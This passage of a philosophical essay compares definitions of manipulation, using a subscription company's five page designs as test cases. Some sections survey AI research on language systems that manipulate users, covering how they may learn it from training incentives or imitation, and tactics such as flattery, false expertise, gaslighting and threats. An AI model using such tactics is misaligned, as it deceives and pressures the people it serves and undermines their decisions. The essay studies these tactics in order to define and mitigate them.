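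Baron's version still excludes an honest persuader who takes care over the accuracy of what she says, but it raises the question of what the influencer must be reckless about. A manager who doesn't care how much the page costs is also reckless about means, and nobody would call that manipulative. The risk that he ignores has to be something like the risk of misleading or wrongly pressuring people, so the definition still needs an account of which means are bad. (Klenk's own theory is similar. He defines manipulation by the influencer's disregard for whether a method reveals reasons to the person.)

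Baron also thinks that manipulators need not be aware of their intention. The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives when she thinks they have paid her too little attention. In Manne's telling, Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

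Joan seems to have an aim that she doesn't recognise, though her relatives might work it out from who gets the presents, so her case does not show that manipulation can happen without a motive. But it does weaken one of Noggle's reasons for using the influencer's own point of view, which was that influencers can tell whether they are manipulating. Someone could keep that advantage by denying that Joan is manipulative. This seems hard to accept, because the same reasoning would excuse many people who are good at not noticing their own motives. It would also make it hard to call young children manipulative, although they sometimes seem to be before they can form very complicated intentions.

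### Failures, accidents and blame

An intent-based definition includes failed attempts. Noggle lists the temptation of Christ as a case of manipulation, although Christ resisted it. Similarly, a manager who orders a false countdown has acted manipulatively even if every user ignores it. Faden and Beauchamp, who require influence to succeed, would disagree, but less than it seems, because Noggle is defining what it is to act manipulatively, which he treats as more basic than being manipulated. He can therefore agree that no user was manipulated and still hold that the manager acted manipulatively, just as a person can lie without being believed.

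If manipulation requires intent, accidental effects do not count. Suppose the company really was going to raise its price and its programmers built an accurate countdown, but the company then cancelled the increase and everyone forgot about the clock. The users who see it form the same false belief as before, and perhaps just as many renew. Yet nobody was trying to mislead them, at least until someone noticed the mistake and decided to leave the clock running. Clearing the staff of manipulation seems fair, but it may be little comfort to the users, who lost just as much money. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* starts from the users' side instead, and argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions.

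The exemption for accidents does not always apply when a company was bound to influence people somehow. Every subscription page has to list some plan first, and the order may affect what people choose. But a company that chooses an order because it expects customers to pick the wrong plan cannot defend itself by pointing out that there had to be some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. This does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

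Defining manipulation by intent also identifies who is to blame, because intentions belong to someone. Jongepier and Klenk observe in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* that when a person manipulates us, we typically know who did it and roughly how to respond, but with YouTube videos or personalised search results it is much less clear who is responsible, if anyone is. For the false countdown, the person to blame is whoever ordered it. But we may not find such a person in a large company where one employee wrote the text, another ran the test and a third looked only at the renewal rate. One chapter in the book argues that manipulation arising from the pursuit of engagement cannot be traced to any individual's intentions.

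### Proving what a company intended

Noggle admits that motives are hard to prove. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle thinks we can seldom be sure of this with strangers, and that it is better to encourage people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of punishment. He suspects this is partly why the law prohibits fraud and perjury but not most other manipulation.

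A manager can also ask for a higher renewal rate and choose not to ask how the team will achieve it, and A/B tests make this easy. If manipulation requires a definite plan to mislead, the company has a reason to keep its managers ignorant. Baron's version removes much of the advantage of ignorance, because deliberately avoiding the question is good evidence of not caring about the answer.

Defenders of intent-based definitions can reply that we infer intentions from conduct all the time. Noggle points out that we can often detect a lie by working out what someone believed and comparing it with what they said. An investigator could likewise compare the countdown's deadline with the company's own price list. The fact that the clock restarts on every visit would also be evidence of intent, since a programmer probably had to arrange that.

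Companies may be easier to investigate than individuals, because employees have to explain their plans to each other. A design brief might specify a deadline "whether or not the price is changing". A log of complaints might show that the company learned the deadline was misleading customers and kept showing it anyway. One email might not prove what the whole company intended, but several documents together with the design could make an innocent explanation very hard to believe.

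This works better for deception than for playing on people's feelings. If the company tells departing users how sad it will be to lose them, there is no price list to compare the message with. An investigator would have to find out how much guilt the staff thought was appropriate, and the staff may never have discussed it. The extra renewals would also be weak evidence of intent, because the company would have wanted them from an honest page too. Much of the evidence would have to come from how the message influences its readers.

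## The case for defining manipulation by how the influence works

Method-based definitions classify an influence by how it works, including whether people notice it. For example, a message telling departing users how sad the company will be to lose them may make them feel guilty without their noticing, or they may notice and give in anyway. These definitions fit the natural reaction that the photo company's accurate information (a) and false countdown (c) produced their 300 renewals in different ways. The difficulty is finding a feature that manipulative methods share and honest ones lack.

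### Hidden influence

In writing about technology, the best-known proposal is that manipulative influence is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating people as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. The vulnerability may be a bias most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or something personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

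This definition separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, because people who face an argument or a threat usually know it. People who have been manipulated find out afterwards, if at all, and then feel played. Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but a hidden temptation or a cleverly framed choice would also count. The definition also covers some nudges but not others. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is open and helps people think. Putting healthy food at eye level plausibly is, since it is supposed to work without the diner noticing, although the benefits might justify it.

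The same three writers discuss real cases in a longer article, *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (2019). In one, an Australian newspaper reported in May 2017 on a leaked Facebook document about advertising to people as young as fourteen. The newspaper said Facebook could tell from these users' posts, pictures and activity when they felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook replied that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, not to target advertisements. The report is evidence that Facebook could have exploited these moods, but not that it did.

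In the gig-work case, Uber's drivers earn the most per ride when drivers are scarce and prices surge, while the company does best with plenty of drivers on the road. A driver who tried to log off might see a message that demand was very high, or that she was "$10 away from making $330". The target was arbitrary, but people dislike stopping just short of a goal. The app also lined up the next ride before the current one had ended, and its maps mixed actual demand with predicted demand.

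The election case is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that targeted political advertising. Sunstein recounts that it obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz, which also collected information about the quiz takers' friends. The firm built psychological profiles to aim messages at what a former employee called people's "inner demons". Sunstein writes only that the firm thought this could change political choices. On an intent-based or method-based definition, the firm may have acted manipulatively even if it could not change them.

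The Uber case also raises the question of what has to be hidden. The driver can read the message, and she probably guesses that the company wants her to keep driving. She may not know that the target is arbitrary or that such targets are hard to resist. Klenk asks whether the hidden thing should be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way somebody produced the message. On the last option, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative. Susser and his co-authors seem to mean the influencer's strategy. But few people know the psychology behind a good lesson or a well-told story either, so to distinguish these from manipulation, the definition has to rely largely on the requirement that the influence exploit a vulnerability.

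The main objection is that some manipulation is open. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Klenk imagines Zaire, an online marketer who is an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had no plans to have children and knows why the advertisements are appearing, but she begins to have doubts anyway. Klenk also borrows a case from Gorin in which Adams is competing for a promotion with Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of Wilson, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and does not hide the hope that she will relapse.

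Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden ones. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can treat it as one more consideration in their decision. This describes a clumsy salesman well, but it does not fit Adams, who never tried to hide anything. Zaire's expertise also does not seem to let her discount the advertisements.

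Klenk also has an objection that does not depend on these examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, then an influence stops being manipulation when the victim sees through it. Whether a car salesman is manipulating a buyer would depend on how alert or lucky the buyer is. This definition could also lead people to conclude that victims should have been more careful, and to spend money on teaching the public to spot tricks when it might be better to regulate the people who use them.

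A defender could avoid this by requiring only an attempt to hide the influence. Susser and his co-authors write that "attempted covertness" is central to manipulation, and that a person who often tries it is manipulative, although Klenk thinks they reject this option. In their view, the victim has to be unaware for the manipulation to succeed, but not for it to be attempted, so they can criticise the salesman whether or not the buyer notices. I think this is enough to answer the worry about blaming victims, although requiring an attempt to hide the influence still leaves out Adams.

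### Bypassing reason

Another influential view is that manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. Subliminal messaging is the classic example, because people cannot think about a picture they never noticed. This view can explain why Adams is manipulating Wilson, since the drinks appeal to a craving and not to her judgement. It also suggests that hiding an influence matters because people can't reason about what they don't know is there.

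In the simplest version, an influence bypasses reason if it bypasses conscious deliberation. Klenk objects that this would count much ordinary testimony as bypassing reason. A traveller who asks a guard for the right platform will usually go there without deliberating about whether to believe the answer, yet the guard has not manipulated anyone. People also choose a brand or a city because they recognise its name, which is sensible when the better options tend to be the famous ones.

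The natural reply is that trusting a reliable source is itself reasonable. The traveller has good grounds for thinking that guards know about platforms, and would probably become suspicious if the guard were laughing. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk accepts that saying all the experts agree that smoking causes cancer gives a reason. But if "reason" includes sensible shortcuts, much manipulation no longer bypasses reason. Someone who buys a product because of a thousand fake reviews is also using a shortcut that is usually sensible.

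Gorin objects that manipulators can leave people's reasoning intact and use it, even by making true claims that lead people to behave rationally. Klenk takes a similar example from the philosophers Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, in which propaganda worked because soldiers thought about what other soldiers would think. During the Second World War, Japanese propagandists promised African American soldiers good treatment if they defected. The soldiers knew the promise was false, and the propagandists knew that they knew. The propagandists wanted white soldiers to worry that the African American soldiers might believe it, or that other white soldiers might think they did. In Klenk's telling, the resulting distrust led the Americans to withdraw the African American units.

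Someone could plausibly say that the propagandists subverted the soldiers' reasoning by giving them bad material to reason from, and that fake reviews do the same to shoppers. This account is harder to apply to peer pressure, where a person may correctly conclude that she would lose a friend by refusing. Defenders of the bypassing view would have to explain what is wrong with her reasoning, or deny that peer pressure is manipulative.

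### Respect for reflective choice

Sunstein avoids part of this problem by using a broader idea. His *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015) proposes that people are manipulative when what they say or do "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" another person's ability to think a choice through. His *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes that manipulation is influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

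The change from "engaging" to "respecting" is useful. A passenger who yells to warn a driver does not engage the driver's powers of reflection. Under the 2015 wording, we would have to say that zero reflection was sufficient in the circumstances. Under the newer wording, the yell is respectful because any driver would want to be warned and there is no time to discuss it.

This definition includes most hidden influence and trickery, and it applies even when people are thinking hard. One of Sunstein's test cases is a beach hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" but leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. Guests may compare hotels carefully and still choose badly, because the hotel has given them a misleading price. Coercion is meant to fall outside the definition. A robber with a gun doesn't respect the victim's choice, but he leaves the victim able to reflect and relies on the victim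 doing so.

A harder test case is a government requirement to put frightening pictures of sick people on cigarette packets. Most smokers learn nothing new from the pictures. One could argue that the government respects smokers by making an easily ignored danger vivid, or that it fails to respect them by scaring them. To decide between these, we need a view about how much fear belongs in a good decision about smoking. In *Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, Klenk objects on roughly these grounds that Sunstein's account relies on an unstated theory of appropriate influence. He adds that many influences make no attempt to engage reflection and are not manipulative.

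This would probably not trouble Sunstein much. He thinks we can call something manipulative first and then ask whether it was wrong, so a government might justifiably manipulate smokers. He also doubts that any single definition will cover everything, and his book offers two. But he grants that his preferred definitions contain something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong. It is hard to decide whether an influence is respectful without doing some of the moral evaluation at the same time. The photo company's lawyers would find the false countdown an easy case, but two fair-minded people could apply this definition to the sad goodbye message and disagree.

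### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account asks why the influencer chose one method over another. M acts manipulatively towards S when two conditions hold:

- M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method.
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Roughly, a manipulator wants you to do something and would have used the same method even if it didn't show you any reason to do it. The manipulator need not be conscious of this. Klenk originally called such influence "careless" but now prefers "indifferent", since manipulators often plan very carefully. The account still refers to an aim, but honest persuaders and manipulators can have the same aim. They differ in whether they chose their method because it shows people reasons.

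The account handles open manipulation well. Anne Barnhill's example is a homeowner who bakes cookies before showing the house to buyers, because the smell will make them like it more. The buyers may know what the homeowner is doing and need not believe anything false. But the smell of cookies is no reason to buy a house, and the homeowner used it anyway because it works. Similarly, whoever shows Zaire the baby advertisements wants sales and does not care whether she has good reasons for wanting a child.

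### What a "watch next" button is for

Klenk also gives a functional reading of the account, which doesn't depend on anyone's intention. Suppose a video service offers a "watch next" button at the end of each video. We can identify what the button is for without knowing what its designer intended. On this reading, the button is manipulative if its function is to keep people watching and doesn't include revealing reasons to watch. Klenk applies the reading to systems that nobody fully directs. For example, some A/B testing software automatically installs whichever page wins. If the winning page has a misleading design, the software installed it because it raised sales, not because it helped customers see whether they had a reason to buy.

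Klenk suggests finding out what a feature is for by comparing a system's actual output with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. The video service, for example, might then have offered a video on a subject the user wants to learn about, with its length and an accurate description. If the service instead keeps choosing videos that end on a cliffhanger, that is some evidence of indifference. Klenk calls this only an indicator and admits that somebody still has to spell out what revealing reasons involves.

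In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, Klenk argues that a system built to maximise engagement is almost bound to be manipulative, because that aim displaces the aim of revealing reasons. One of his examples is the nutrition app Cronometer, which emails customers to say that most people who log an activity in their first week keep using the app. The email gives customers a reason to log something, but on Klenk's account it is still manipulative if the company would have sent any email that worked. Christopher Burr, whose work on software agents Klenk uses, objected that a system might reveal reasons in order to win people's trust. Klenk answered that the reasons would still be only a means to engagement.

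This has a strange consequence for the photo company's accurate information (a). Suppose the company kept that page only because 300 people renewed, and would also have kept a false page with the same result. Then the company acted manipulatively, although users saw only true and relevant facts. If a more scrupulous manager had chosen the same page, nobody would have acted manipulatively. This is easier to accept because Klenk is defining manipulative action and leaves open what it takes for a person to be manipulated, so he does not have to say that the users were.

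A pleasant interface may also count as manipulative. If the company chooses soft colours because they make people stay longer, the colours work like the smell of cookies. They are not manipulative if the company chose them only to make the text easier to read, because it was not trying to change what users do.

The reminder that users asked for (b) is harder to classify. Klenk discusses reminders from the meditation app Headspace, and thinks they are manipulative if the company wants engagement by any means, but not if it wants to show users that they have a reason to meditate. His test is whether the designers would have sent the reminders even if they revealed no reasons. (Klenk's text calls the reminders manipulative if the answer is "no", which looks like a slip, since his own description of a manipulator requires "yes".) A weekly message about backing up photos arguably passes, because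 it reminds the user of a reason they already had. But an alarm clock seems to fail, because its noise is meant to get people out of bed and reveals no reason to get up. The sleeper set the alarm herself, but neither of the two conditions depends on whether the person asked for the influence.

Klenk accepts that his account counts many ordinary sales as manipulative, along with a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. He replies that "manipulative" is a neutral word and that such acts are often permissible. This is consistent, but it fits poorly with *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, where he calls manipulation "a morally dubious form of influence". He also rejects the continuum model there, partly because it would burden designers with requirements about harmless influence. His own account could do the same, since it includes soft colours and alarm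 clocks. He acknowledges the risk that all generative AI would count as manipulative, which he says would not be helpful at all.

Indifference therefore seems more useful as a reason to look closely at a design than as proof that something is wrong with it, because people may have asked for the influence or be quite happy with it. "Would you have kept this if it told users nothing?" is still a good question to put to a product team.

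### A definition with alternatives

Since each of these tests misses some cases, several researchers have combined them. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, count a language system's communication as manipulative if a person registers something from the system and responds in a way that benefits it, as a result of any one of three causes:

- The system has bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
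- The person has adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost if they don't do what it says.

Any one of the causes on the list is enough. The list draws on the bypassing view, Noggle's trickery account and accounts of manipulation as pressure, so it can cover charm, guilt trips, gaslighting and threats to stop talking to the user.

This definition does not require intent. The benefit condition partly replaces intent by separating systematic manipulation from random error. Developers usually know what score they trained a system to raise, so they can check whether the person's response would raise it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that the score alone is often not enough, because a model may have learned to manipulate from its training data, by imitating people on the internet.

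Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition "may be too wide-ranging". Suppose a chatbot trained on user ratings tells a joke that briefly makes the user believe something false. The punchline corrects the belief, and the user laughs and gives a high rating. The joke is manipulative under the definition because the user registered something, had a faulty mental state and responded in a way that benefited the system. A sad story or a plot twist could also meet these conditions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that some of these cases might not count as manipulation if the system makes clear that it is providing entertainment. They also say that, for safety, they would rather know about every such behaviour, even when it helps the person.

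That is reasonable for researchers deciding what to monitor, because a false alarm does them little harm. It would be a bad rule for deciding what a chatbot may do, because it could rule out most fiction.

### A list of mechanisms

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, including Kenton and Susser, 2024) gives a later, narrower and more detailed definition. Outputs are manipulative if they are likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, if they do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if they are likely to damage the autonomy, quality or integrity of people's decision-making. A joke would normally fail the last condition. The definition requires neither intent nor success, because it concerns what outputs are likely to do.

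The researchers distinguish harm done by the process of influence from harm done by its outcome. If an AI system used sound arguments to persuade someone to eat better, the person might then develop an eating disorder, which would be a harmful outcome even though the process was honest. The researchers focus on process because outcomes depend so much on the person. Tracking calories could help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight.

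They group the ways in which a model can influence people into six mechanisms:

- trust and rapport, for example through flattery, mirroring or agreeing with whatever the user thinks
- anthropomorphism, where the system seems human because it says "I", has a name or simulates feelings
- personalisation, where it adapts to a user's views, mood or personality
- deception and lack of transparency, such as false expertise or realistic fake content
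- manipulative strategies, including social pressure, fearmongering, gaslighting, scapegoating and threats
- alteration of the choice environment, through defaults, decoys, anchoring or selective evidence

Not all of these mechanisms are manipulative in themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues find little inherent harm in personalisation, and say that choosing arguments to suit the listener can be part of rational persuasion. A system that knows about a user's past burnout is giving relevant advice when it suggests a break, but the same knowledge would help a system frighten an anxious person. Building rapport carries more risk, because a system that seems to care about the user may give the false impression that it has feelings.

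The list is more practical than a one-line definition because developers can test for flattery or false expertise directly, but they must still decide when an influence becomes manipulative. The researchers concede that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence about the benefits of exercise while shaming clients about their bodies. A checker could mark the shaming as manipulative and the evidence as fine, but a client hears both, and it may be impossible to tell which one led her to exercise.

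### Four axes

Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe possible definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They explain why each axis is hard both to include and to leave out, and they do not settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its score in training, and researchers can draw causal diagrams to look for such incentives. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect a significant share of learned manipulation to come from incentives, and changing those incentives may prevent it. But an incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because even an untrained system could, by an extraordinary fluke, produce perfectly manipulative messages.

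Intent here means that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Researchers disagree about how to measure intent and how much of it to require. But if the definition leaves intent out, some accidents will count as manipulation. Systems often try actions more or less at random during training, and one of these could happen to be hidden, harmful and good for the score, although the system might never repeat it.

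They think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. In their view, an influence that people are aware of is persuasion if they meaningfully agree to it and coercion if they don't. I doubt this division works. Zaire is aware of the baby advertisements and hasn't agreed to them, but nobody is coercing her, since she loses nothing by not buying. Covertness is also difficult to measure. People may be unaware of how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it or that it is there at all, and it is unclear which of these matters. Asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may also prompt them to say yes.

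Including harm in the definition requires a judgement about which changes in people are bad, and for political beliefs this will always be controversial. Without harm, however, the definition may cover influence that people want and benefit from, such as the maths tutoring program.

The four axes still help describe a disagreement. One researcher may say that a feed manipulates users because its training rewards outrage, and another may deny it because users know what the feed is like. They could agree on all the facts but be using different axes.

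### Whether designers need a single thing to avoid

Klenk objects that a combined definition is too broad if any one of its alternatives is too broad. Kenton and colleagues' definition, for example, inherits the problem with testimony if relying on testimony bypasses deliberation. Klenk also objects that a list doesn't explain what the different forms of manipulation have in common, and that it gives designers no single thing to avoid. A disclaimer might deal with hidden influence but do nothing about pressure, so a team that promises a "non-manipulative" product would have to say which kind of manipulation it meant each time. Regulators would face the same problem, because different wrongs may call for different responses.

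A possible reply, which Klenk credits to an anonymous referee, is that the tests could work as a family resemblance. Members of a family can resemble each other without all sharing any one feature. Similarly, bypassing deliberation would be one sign of manipulation but would not be enough on its own. The guard on the station platform shows at most one of the signs, so would not count as manipulative. Klenk also credits a referee with the example of software for detecting hate speech, which already works with a mixture of signs.

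Klenk doubts that such software could detect manipulation reliably, because the words alone often don't show whether a statement is manipulative. "You promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. He thinks a classifier would need information about motives and context. This is a good argument against judging single sentences, but it applies less to a product team, which knows the context, can read whole conversations and can find out why it chose a design.

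His point about the missing common factor is right as theory, but I think it matters less for design. Doctors treat bacterial and viral infections differently and still find "infection" a useful word. A team can check its product for false claims, then for pressure, then for tricks with defaults, and fix each problem in its own way. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, recommends something similar for the law. He would probably start by prohibiting the most egregious practices, because a general legal right could easily be too vague or too broad. But a list will miss new methods, and a general question such as Klenk's can help with those.

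### The five designs compared

The table applies the accounts to the photo company's five designs. Some answers are my extensions of these accounts, because Kenton et al. and El-Sayed et al. wrote about the output of language systems, not subscription pages. I left out the four axes because they don't give a yes or no answer.

| Account | (a) Accurate information | (b) Requested reminder | (c) False countdown | (d) Tiring cancellation | (e) Threat to delete photos |
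|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | Yes | No, if users can see the obstruction | No, the threat is open |
| Bypassing reason | No | No | Only if the rush stops users thinking | Doubtful | No |
| Sunstein | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, coercion |
| Klenk's indifference | Only if chosen purely because it works | Only if chosen purely because it works | Yes | Yes | Yes, coercion can be a kind of manipulation |
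| Kenton and colleagues | No | No | Yes, a faulty belief | Yes, pressure | Yes, pressure |
| El-Sayed and colleagues | No | No | Yes, misrepresentation | Unclear, not on their list | Threats are on their list, but may be coercion |

The accounts come closest to agreeing that the countdown is manipulative. The bypassing view is the exception, because a user who believes the clock may reason sensibly from a false deadline. The accounts disagree most about the tiring cancellation process. *Preventing Theft* (Sunstein, 2025) describes "sludge", or friction that gets in people's way, as something manipulators use, but a definition that requires hidden influence has trouble covering an obstacle that every user can see.

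## Whether successful behaviour change separates manipulation from persuasion

Most definitions based on method would call the photo company's false countdown (c) manipulative, but not its accurate information (a) or the reminder users had asked for (b). Defining manipulation as successful behaviour change doesn't allow this distinction, because all three designs raised renewals by the same amount.

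### The overlap argument

The difficulty does not depend on one company's figures. The general argument goes like this:

1. To persuade someone is already to succeed in influencing her.
2. When the persuader wants her to do something, this success often shows in her behaviour.
3. So honest persuasion often brings about successful behaviour change, and so does manipulation.
4. A feature that both of them have cannot be what marks one off from the other.
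5. So successful behaviour change is not what marks manipulation off from persuasion.

Design (a) is a clear case of honest persuasion. The reminder (b) hardly argues for anything, but unlike the countdown (c), it didn't mislead users. A researcher who saw only the renewal figures could not tell which group had seen the countdown. Repeating the test on a million users wouldn't help her, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the same renewal rate for all three groups.

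The argument refutes the claim that success is sufficient for manipulation, but not Faden and Beauchamp's view that it is necessary. Murder requires a death, even though deaths also have other causes, such as heart attacks. Similarly, perhaps a person has been manipulated only if something about them has changed.

The argument also concerns only behaviour. The countdown and the accurate page affected users' beliefs differently, and an effect-based definition could use that difference. But false beliefs are a sign of deception in particular. A message that makes departing users feel guilty may leave all their beliefs true, so a definition based only on false beliefs would not cover it. An effect-based definition needs a more general account of which changes are bad.

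### Whether persuasion has to succeed

The claim that persuasion requires success comes from ordinary usage. Worthington's *What is Persuasion?* describes how the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe looks for features shared by cases that nearly everyone would accept as persuasion. One is success, since "I tried to persuade her, but I failed" makes sense, but "I persuaded her, but I failed" does not. O'Keefe defines persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state" through communication, where the other person has some measure of freedom.

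This supports the first step of the argument. It also explains why the second step says only that success "often" shows in behaviour, since O'Keefe puts the change in the person's mind. In Worthington's example, a student might persuade Alex that a minor in communication would help his career, even if he never signs up for one.

O'Keefe's definition doesn't mention honesty, so the false countdown seems to count as persuasion. The company deliberately used a message to change what users believed, it succeeded, and users remained free to cancel. The overlap argument is therefore clearest when "persuasion" means honest or rational persuasion.

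Fogg's definition of persuasion requires only an attempt to change attitudes or behaviour. The textbook chapter *Persuasion* also counts failed attempts, though it acknowledges that some people would want to add effectiveness as a requirement. It does require intention, so a student asleep on a couch has not persuaded a passer-by who decides to take a nap. If these definitions are right, the first step is false, because a person can engage in persuasion without changing anyone's mind.

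Weakening the premise from "persuasion always succeeds" to "honest persuasion sometimes succeeds", which nobody denies, fixes the argument. Design (a) is a clear case of honest persuasion succeeding, and one such case is enough to show that success is not unique to manipulation.

Requiring success for manipulation but not for persuasion would change only how failed attempts are classified, so it would not affect the three designs, which all succeeded. It would also treat the failures oddly, since a false countdown is still dishonest when users ignore it.

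### Persuasive technology with and without deception

Fogg's definition draws part of the boundary by excluding coercion and deception, so software that relies on either is not persuasive technology in his sense. The accurate information and the reminder qualify, but the false countdown does not, regardless of how many renewals it produces.

Smids argues in *The voluntariness of persuasive technology* that persuasion requires the change in behaviour to be voluntary. Coercive technologies fail this requirement because they control people by force or a credible threat. Manipulative technologies fail it because they influence people in ways that people are not aware of and cannot control. Smids proposes assessing a product by asking whether something external is controlling the user and whether she is acting intentionally. A user who renews a subscription because of a countdown to a false deadline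 acts intentionally, since she reads the page and presses the button. But it is doubtful whether she renews voluntarily, because she doesn't know the deadline is false.

Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2018), in *Coercion and Deception in Persuasive Technologies*, found both coercion and deception on ordinary platforms and dropped Fogg's exclusion of them from their own definition. Under their definition, all five of the photo company's designs can be persuasive technology, so researchers can study a product's behaviour-changing features together, including the dishonest ones. Under Fogg's definition, someone studying a largely honest app with one false countdown would have to say that either the app or one of its screens was not persuasive technology.

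Under the broader definition, calling a product "persuasive" no longer counts in its favour. Fogg's definition keeps some of that favourable meaning by excluding coercion and deception, but it does not exclude all manipulation. A message that plays on users' guilt may involve neither coercion nor deception, so it could count as persuasive technology for both Fogg and Kampik and colleagues, even though many people would call it manipulative.

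A more recent review, *Computational persuasion technologies, explainability, and ethical-legal implications*, keeps the stricter usage. It distinguishes persuasion from manipulation and coercion because persuasion leaves people with all the alternatives they already had, and may give them more. This criterion separates persuasion from coercion better than it separates persuasion from manipulation. The countdown also leaves users with every alternative they had before, including renewing tomorrow at the same price, but it changes how they see those alternatives. The review also mentions manipulation that distorts people's perception, which is the more useful contrast here.

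None of these definitions uses the size of the behaviour change to draw the boundary. Fogg excludes certain methods from the start, whereas anyone who follows Kampik and colleagues has to draw the boundary afterwards, among the technologies their broader term includes.

### Manipulation as a kind of persuasion

Some of the dispute is only about whether the word "persuasion" covers manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. They define persuasion as influence that a person can at least theoretically resist, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum use "persuasion" only for the rational kind and contrast it with manipulation.

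El-Sayed and colleagues, in their Google DeepMind paper, can call the false countdown persuasion, while Susser and his co-authors can say it isn't. The two groups could still agree about everything the countdown does to users and what is wrong with it. El-Sayed and colleagues introduce manipulation by quoting the definition from *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, and Susser is an author of both papers.

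El-Sayed and colleagues treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, so the sensible question is what separates it from rational persuasion. Because their definitions of the two begin with the same clause about likely effects, that clause cannot distinguish them. The definition of rational persuasion then requires relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, whereas the definition of manipulation refers to exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

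*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, also uses "persuasion" for both kinds. One reason is that a person or AI system told in an experiment to change somebody's opinion will probably use a mixture of rational and manipulative strategies, and researchers need a word for the whole mixture. The wide sense is also already common in AI research. However, the narrow sense makes it harder for a company to call its product "persuasive" and let customers assume that it gives good reasons.

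Jones and Bergen also think there may often be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and they give the selective use of facts as an example. Suppose the photo company's page correctly lists the price and features but omits that most of its users already have enough free storage with their phones. Some people would say that a seller has no duty to advertise the alternatives, and others would say that the page misleads by what it leaves out. Neither way of arranging the terms settles this disagreement. Jones and Bergen suggest that how well the distinction holds up may be an empirical question, although researchers would still need some standard for how much a fair argument has to include.

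### Counting only unwelcome changes

The effect theorist's best reply to the overlap argument is to count only changes in behaviour that the person would not endorse on reflection. Tarsney's definition is a careful version of this. Honest persuasion and manipulation both change behaviour, but perhaps only manipulation tends to produce changes that people would reject on reflection. Users who renewed because they learned about a useful feature would probably stand by their decision, while many of those who hurried to beat a false deadline would not.

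This is much better than counting renewals. But honest methods usually lead to choices that people endorse, and tricks often lead to choices they don't, so ordinary cases cannot show whether the endorsement or the method separates persuasion from manipulation. The reply needs testing on cases where a trick leads to a choice the person endorses, or an honest method leads to one they don't.

#### A true argument that someone regrets

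El-Sayed and colleagues give another example of honest persuasion that ends in harm, in which someone agrees to give a child a nutritious meal without any way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. If a health app had persuaded the child's parent with accurate facts about nutrition, the parent would regret following the advice, but it would be strange to say that the app had manipulated her.

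The effect theorist can answer that the test is whether the parent would have endorsed the choice after careful reflection at the time, not whether she regretted it later. If nobody could have known about the allergy, she would have endorsed the choice, so by this test the app did not manipulate her.

But suppose a clinic had recorded the allergy years earlier and neither the parent nor the app knew. If reflection must include all existing information, the parent would have rejected the meal, and the app's honest advice seems manipulative. If reflection includes only what the person knew at the time, the advice is not manipulative, but neither is the false countdown, because a user who believes the price will rise tomorrow could reflect at length and still endorse renewing today.

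One solution is to judge each case by the information that the influencer had, or should have found out and passed on. This would classify the countdown as manipulative but not the app. However, it requires us to judge whether the influencer behaved properly, which the effect-based definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

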